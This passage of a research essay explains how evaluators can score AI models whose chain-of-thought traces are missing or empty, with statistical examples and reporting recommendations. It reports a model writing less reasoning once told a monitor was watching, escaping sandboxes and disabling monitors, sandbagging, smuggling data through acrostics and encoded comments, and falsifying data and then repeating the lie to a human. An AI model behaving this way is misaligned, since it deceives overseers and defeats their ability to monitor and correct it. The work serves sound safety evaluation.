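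People at OpenAI differ, at least in emphasis. Korbak, who had moved there after leading the 2025 position paper, called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and said it had "no good substitute now". The Stack also quotes Pachocki, the chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. AISI says alignment is not solved and gives this as the reason oversight is needed.

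Alignment and monitoring are also less separate than OpenAI's wording suggests. A developer that relies on alignment needs evidence that its model is aligned, and much of the best evidence has come from reading models' written reasoning. If that evidence weakens, so does the case for trusting the model's alignment, unless developers find another way to check.

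## How should evaluators test and score a model that stays silent?

When a run contains no reasoning text, evaluators should first find out whether the model wrote none or the text exists but never reached them. If the model wrote none, they should still score the run. Leaving out such runs makes a monitor look better than it is, especially when the model tends to stay silent while misbehaving.

### Which silence is it?

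When no reasoning appears, an outside tester can't tell from the output whether the model wrote none, the developer withheld the trace, or the developer's software failed to deliver a summary.

On AISI's long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summaries were missing. If AISI had treated every missing summary as an empty trace, it would have concluded that Astra mostly worked without writing out its reasoning. But blaming the software for every gap could have led AISI to overlook runs in which Astra really wrote nothing. AISI intends to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber evaluations and, according to OpenAI's system card, warned that the gaps could undermine that monitoring.

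Withheld reasoning traces limit what testers can compare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. So when it counted how often each model's reasoning mentioned being tested, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

The quickest way to tell these cases apart is to check how many reasoning tokens the run used. If the count is zero, the model was silent. If it is 3,000 and no text arrived, the model wrote reasoning that the evaluator didn't receive, and the evaluator can ask the developer to share the text or run the monitor on it. A developer can share the count without revealing any of the reasoning.

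Some traces contain only a few words, so evaluators need a cut-off for what counts as "nearly empty". They should set it before they see the results, because moving it afterwards could change the score. They should also check the answer, code comments and tool calls for reasoning that would normally be in the trace.

### Silent runs are missing data

Suppose evaluators have 100 runs in which they know that a model misbehaved. The model wrote a trace in 60 of them, and a monitor that reads only traces catches 54. The monitor has caught 90% of the runs with traces, but only 54% of all the runs:

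$$\frac{54}{100} = \frac{60}{100} \times \frac{54}{60}$$

Someone trying to improve the monitor needs the 90%, because it measures how well the monitor reads. But better reading would add little, since even a monitor that read perfectly would catch only 60 of the 100. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs. That decision requires the 54%, because a developer who relied on the 90% would expect the monitor to miss 10 of every 100 such runs, when it would miss 46.

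Evaluators often don't know which runs involved misbehavior and use the monitor to estimate how common it is. Dropping silent runs doesn't distort the estimate if silence is equally common in runs with and without misbehavior, but can distort it badly otherwise. The made-up figures below assume 1,000 runs, 100 of which involve misbehavior, and a monitor that reads every trace correctly.

| Harmless runs that are silent | Misbehaving runs that are silent | Misbehavior among runs with traces |
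|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 60 of 600 (10.0%) |
| 10% | 40% | 60 of 870 (6.9%) |
| 10% | 80% | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
| 40% | 10% | 90 of 630 (14.3%) |

The true rate is 10% in every row. In the third row, the estimate is about a quarter of that, even though the monitor made no mistakes. The estimate can also be too high, as in the last row, if a model doesn't write out its reasoning on easy, harmless tasks but has to in order to misbehave.

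An OpenAI experiment shows that a model can write out less of its reasoning when told that the reasoning is monitored, which would mislead an evaluator. The company planted a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable service that was off limits, next to a hard hacking task. Astra didn't attack the honeypot on its own, so OpenAI told it to. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its tool calls. The message didn't ask Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Even at the highest reasoning efforts, some successful attacks had no written reasoning.

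This doesn't happen in every test. When OpenAI told Astra to fail questions on purpose and that its reasoning was being monitored, the monitor caught about as many cases as before. The honeypot message also described exactly what the monitor couldn't see. But the honeypot experiment is enough to rule out treating silence as random by default.

#### Putting limits on what silence hides

If nothing else is known about the silent runs, evaluators can still report a range. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs have traces and the monitor correctly finds misbehavior in 30 of them. The overall rate is 3% if none of the silent runs involved misbehavior and 43% if all of them did. The range is wide because 400 runs have no traces, but other evidence can narrow it.

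OpenAI already does something similar with refusals. When a model refuses to answer a question in a test of dangerous biological knowledge, evaluators can't tell whether it knew the answer, so OpenAI also reports what the model's score would be if every refusal counted as a success. On one set of questions about practical lab knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI's threshold, based on experts' answers, is 80%, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on how refusals are counted.

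Refusals also affect the sandbox results that 凤凰网 reports. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, but it refused the task in 64% of all runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandboxes, only about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The 45% is still the better guide to what the model can do once it tries.

#### Comparing traces of equal length

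Astra writes less than Sol, so OpenAI also compared how well monitors did when the two models' traces were about equally long. In three of its test environments, most of Astra's disadvantage disappeared among longer traces. Astra remained harder to monitor in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that came with a patient's opinion. In those two, its traces gave reasons that looked independent of what had influenced the answer.

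Matching lengths helps explain why monitoring got worse, but it also removes the empty traces that caused much of the decline. An overseer can't choose runs of matching length. When OpenAI ran both models at medium effort without matching lengths, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. Evaluators need to report the matched comparison to explain the cause and the unmatched one to show what monitors will face.

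### Counting what models say about being tested

Silence also distorts counts of what appears in models' reasoning. Suppose a model writes traces in 800 of 1,000 runs, and 20% of those traces mention a suspicion of being tested. That makes 160 runs, or 16% of the total. If its successor writes traces in only 400 of 1,000 runs and 20% of them mention the suspicion, the count falls to 80, or 8% of the total, although the new model may be just as suspicious as the old one.

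Dividing by the number of traces gives 20% for both models, which is a better comparison but can still mislead. If the successor writes traces mainly on hard tasks, and hard tasks look more like tests, its rate could rise without any change in how readily it becomes suspicious.

OpenAI made a correction along these lines on 9 September 2026, six days after it published Astra's system card. It revised a section on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only about its task. OpenAI now calls this "verbalized metagaming" and stresses that it measures only what models write in their chains of thought. It also removed a chart comparing metrics, to reduce confusion.

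The revised section separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model also acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. For example, a model might leave a honeypot alone because it has worked out that it is a trap. Its good behavior would then be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. OpenAI has another model read the traces to find such cases, but acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behavior. OpenAI also tracks the rate throughout training, because models may stop writing such reasoning legibly.

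#### When rising and falling counts are informative

Counts of test awareness mostly rose with Astra. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same effort setting. Less writing can't easily explain an increase, because it gives a model fewer chances to mention a test. If anything, the true increase would be larger. The rate was 50.6% at Astra's maximum effort, but it may have been higher only because longer traces contain more of those chances.

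A fall is harder to interpret. In the honeypot test, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about other AI agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. Astra's shorter traces might account for part of the difference. OpenAI also compared the models' actions by giving both access to a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave. Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed them. These results support the conclusion that Astra is less inclined to get involved with other agents, which the traces alone couldn't have established.

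OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behavior in the coding simulation. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had voiced awareness. The check is useful, but it can't exclude runs in which a model suspected a test without writing that down. The flags also depend on what the model wrote, because OpenAI judged misbehavior in these runs from the chain of thought.

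A better check is to measure how realistic the test looks. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of records, one from real work and one from the simulation, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This measure doesn't depend on Astra writing down its suspicions, though Astra may notice flaws in a simulation that Sol misses.

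A low rate of misbehavior is weaker evidence of alignment when the model often recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because Astra so often recognized the tests, and because testing time was short, Apollo didn't consider its low rates substantial evidence about its alignment. If Astra had written nothing about being tested, the same rates might have looked much more reassuring.

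### Getting the model to write more

No method can recover reasoning that a model never wrote, so evaluators need other evidence about silent runs. Developers should probably start by testing whether the model can do the dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, because the result shows how much an empty trace should worry them. Outside evaluators often can't run that test, but they can usually raise the model's reasoning effort.

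*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper in which Guan and colleagues introduced the g-mean² score, supports raising effort because it found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra gives a more specific reason. Astra had to break out of a sandbox and disable a monitoring process while doing an ordinary coding task. At low effort, it more often got past monitors that read only its reasoning. At higher effort, it had more chances to reveal what it was doing, and sometimes did.

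But higher effort doesn't guarantee a trace, as the silent honeypot attacks show. Higher effort may also change what the model does, and a trace from a high-effort run can't show what happened in a different run at low effort. If a developer plans to release a model at low effort, tests at high effort can supplement tests at low effort but not replace them.

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, developers can also deploy a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model can match the larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computing power.

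Evaluators can also require written reasoning and compare the model's behavior with and without the requirement. Suppose a model that is free to skip its reasoning deletes a file it should have kept in 12 of 200 tasks. When evaluators require reasoning on the same tasks, it does so in only 2. The requirement has changed the behavior, so the new traces can't explain most of the original deletions. If the model instead deletes files in 11 tasks, mostly the same ones as before, the traces are a more plausible explanation of the original deletions. They still might not give the real reason, since required reasoning may play no part in the action.

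This design is based on tests that add a cue to the prompt, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* classifies as intervention evaluations. Instead of adding a cue, evaluators change whether the model writes out its reasoning. They could add a third condition that mentions a monitor, since the honeypot experiment showed that this alone can lead a model to write no trace.

Asking a model for more revealing reasoning may not work. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, OpenAI prompted Astra to be either more or less monitorable. Prompting for less made Astra's reasoning less revealing, but prompting for more didn't help the monitor. A model with a reason to look safe could exploit its control over what its reasoning reveals during tests, which OpenAI acknowledges could lead to false conclusions about how monitorable the model is.

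### Testing the task without written reasoning

Evaluators estimate a no-CoT time horizon from mathematics problems, so it may be a poor guide to whether a model can silently sabotage a login system. To find out, they can give the model that task, or the hardest part of it, with reasoning switched off. If the model fails every time, it probably needs to write out its reasoning to succeed, so a successful attempt should leave text for a monitor to read. If it succeeds half the time, an empty trace is only weak evidence that it hasn't sabotaged the system.

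Evaluators also have to stop the model from writing out its reasoning in tool calls or the final output. OpenAI's tests without reasoning included tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, to keep Astra from doing this. Agents can usually write in these places, so an evaluator might run the task twice, once with such reasoning blocked to measure what the model can do silently, and once with it allowed to see where the reasoning goes.

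OpenAI has also tested tasks that require written reasoning. It chose mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then told Astra to solve them secretly during a programming job and hide each answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. This is good evidence for relying on reasoning traces when evaluators have shown that a task needs them. But the monitor was already looking for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to recognize than a harmful purpose behind relevant work.

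A model that fails a test without writing out its reasoning doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It may never have been trained to work that way, like the Qwen models that couldn't track four shuffled cups, or it may be failing on purpose. The result applies only to the version tested, so a developer has to repeat the test for each new model. Outside evaluators can't run the test on Astra without OpenAI's help.

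### Judging actions

Evaluators can check an agent's actions even when it writes no reasoning, and the actions can be enough to reveal misbehavior. In the honeypot experiment, a monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught every successful attack, including those with no reasoning. UK AISI describes a cyber test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure. That set off a security alert without anyone having to read the model's reasoning.

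Reasoning still helps monitors a lot with subtler misbehavior. Averaged over OpenAI's standard tests, monitors that could read reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs. Deliberate failure is the hardest case. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the company's production monitoring caught almost none of this deliberate failure, even though it had access to the full record of each run.

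Evaluators can learn more by comparing scores across many questions than from a single answer. OpenAI knew which answers were deliberate failures because it had also run the questions without the instruction to fail. Evaluators who don't know whether a model is sandbagging can't make the same comparison, but they can vary anything that might give it a motive, such as whether the prompt presents the questions as practice or as a safety test. A 16-point gap over hundreds of questions would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so it would show that the framing affected performance, though not why.

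An action monitor can score better on a model because the model is worse at hiding what it does. Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, partly because its final answers more often cited what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. But in a test where both models had to smuggle out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. This made Astra easier to catch, but a later model might hide the figures better.

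Monitors of actions also miss cases, so evaluators need to measure how many. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the number of attempts the monitor detects as a lower bound on the true number.

### Asking for an explanation afterwards

Evaluators can ask a silent model why it acted as it did. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they were asked follow-up questions and the monitor was given the reasoning they wrote while answering. Taylor mentions models' own admissions as one way people catch deliberate misbehavior.

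However, the model's explanation may not be true. After falsifying data in Apollo's test, Astra repeated the false claims to a human in some follow-up conversations, or withheld corrections. A confession is therefore stronger evidence than a denial, but evaluators should check both against logs and files.

Evaluators can also measure how far to trust a particular model's explanations. If they add cues to prompts and repeated runs show that the cues changed the answers, they know at least part of the true cause. They can then ask the model to explain its silent runs and count how often it mentions the cue. If it does so in only 30% of cases, its explanations aren't reliable, though the ones that mention the cue may still be useful. This test works only while the model is available, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in no longer was.

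### Reading activations

Taylor reports that evaluators can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have built into a model, as long as the model is aware of the goal. Evaluators can examine the numbers inside the network, which exist in every run whether or not the model writes anything. They can also write the first words of an answer for the model, such as the start of a confession, and let it continue.

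These results come from models with goals that researchers implanted, and a goal that arises in ordinary training may leave different signs. Probes may also fail on silent runs, which are the runs where evaluators need them. They are easiest to train on runs where the written reasoning shows what the model was doing, but the model's activations may look different when it writes nothing. Evaluators should therefore test a probe on silent runs where they know the truth, for example by switching off reasoning and instructing the model to misbehave in half of the runs.

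More realistic tests don't tell the people trying to detect sandbagging which models are doing it. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten detection methods. Most outside evaluators don't have access to a leading model's activations, so for now work that uses them depends on developers or on special agreements with them. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

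### What a report should state

No agreed standard exists for reporting on silent runs, although the Frontier Model Forum has called for standard ways to measure monitorability. Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators verify each company's reports of "opaque serial depth", or how many dependent steps its models can carry out without passing through readable text. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Evaluators could verify them without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

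In the list below, "established" means at least one leading developer or government institute already does what the item describes. "Inference" means the item follows from the arguments above but is not yet a recognized practice.

| What to state | Status |
|---|---|
| Whether the monitor saw reasoning, actions or both | Established |
| How many runs had no trace, a withheld trace or a missing summary | Inference, though AISI has reported missing summaries |
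| The detection rate over all runs, next to the rate for runs with traces | Inference |
| How often the model was silent in harmful and in harmless runs | Inference |
| Results at each reasoning effort and for traces of similar length | Established |
| What the model can do without writing, on mathematics | Established |
| What the model can do without writing, on the dangerous task itself | Inference |
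| A range that allows for what the missing data could hide | Established for refusals, inference for silent runs |
| That counts of suspicion cover only what the model wrote | Established at OpenAI since September 2026 |
| How many runs had traces in which the model could have voiced suspicion | Inference |
| Opaque serial depth, verified by outsiders | Proposed by Redwood Research |
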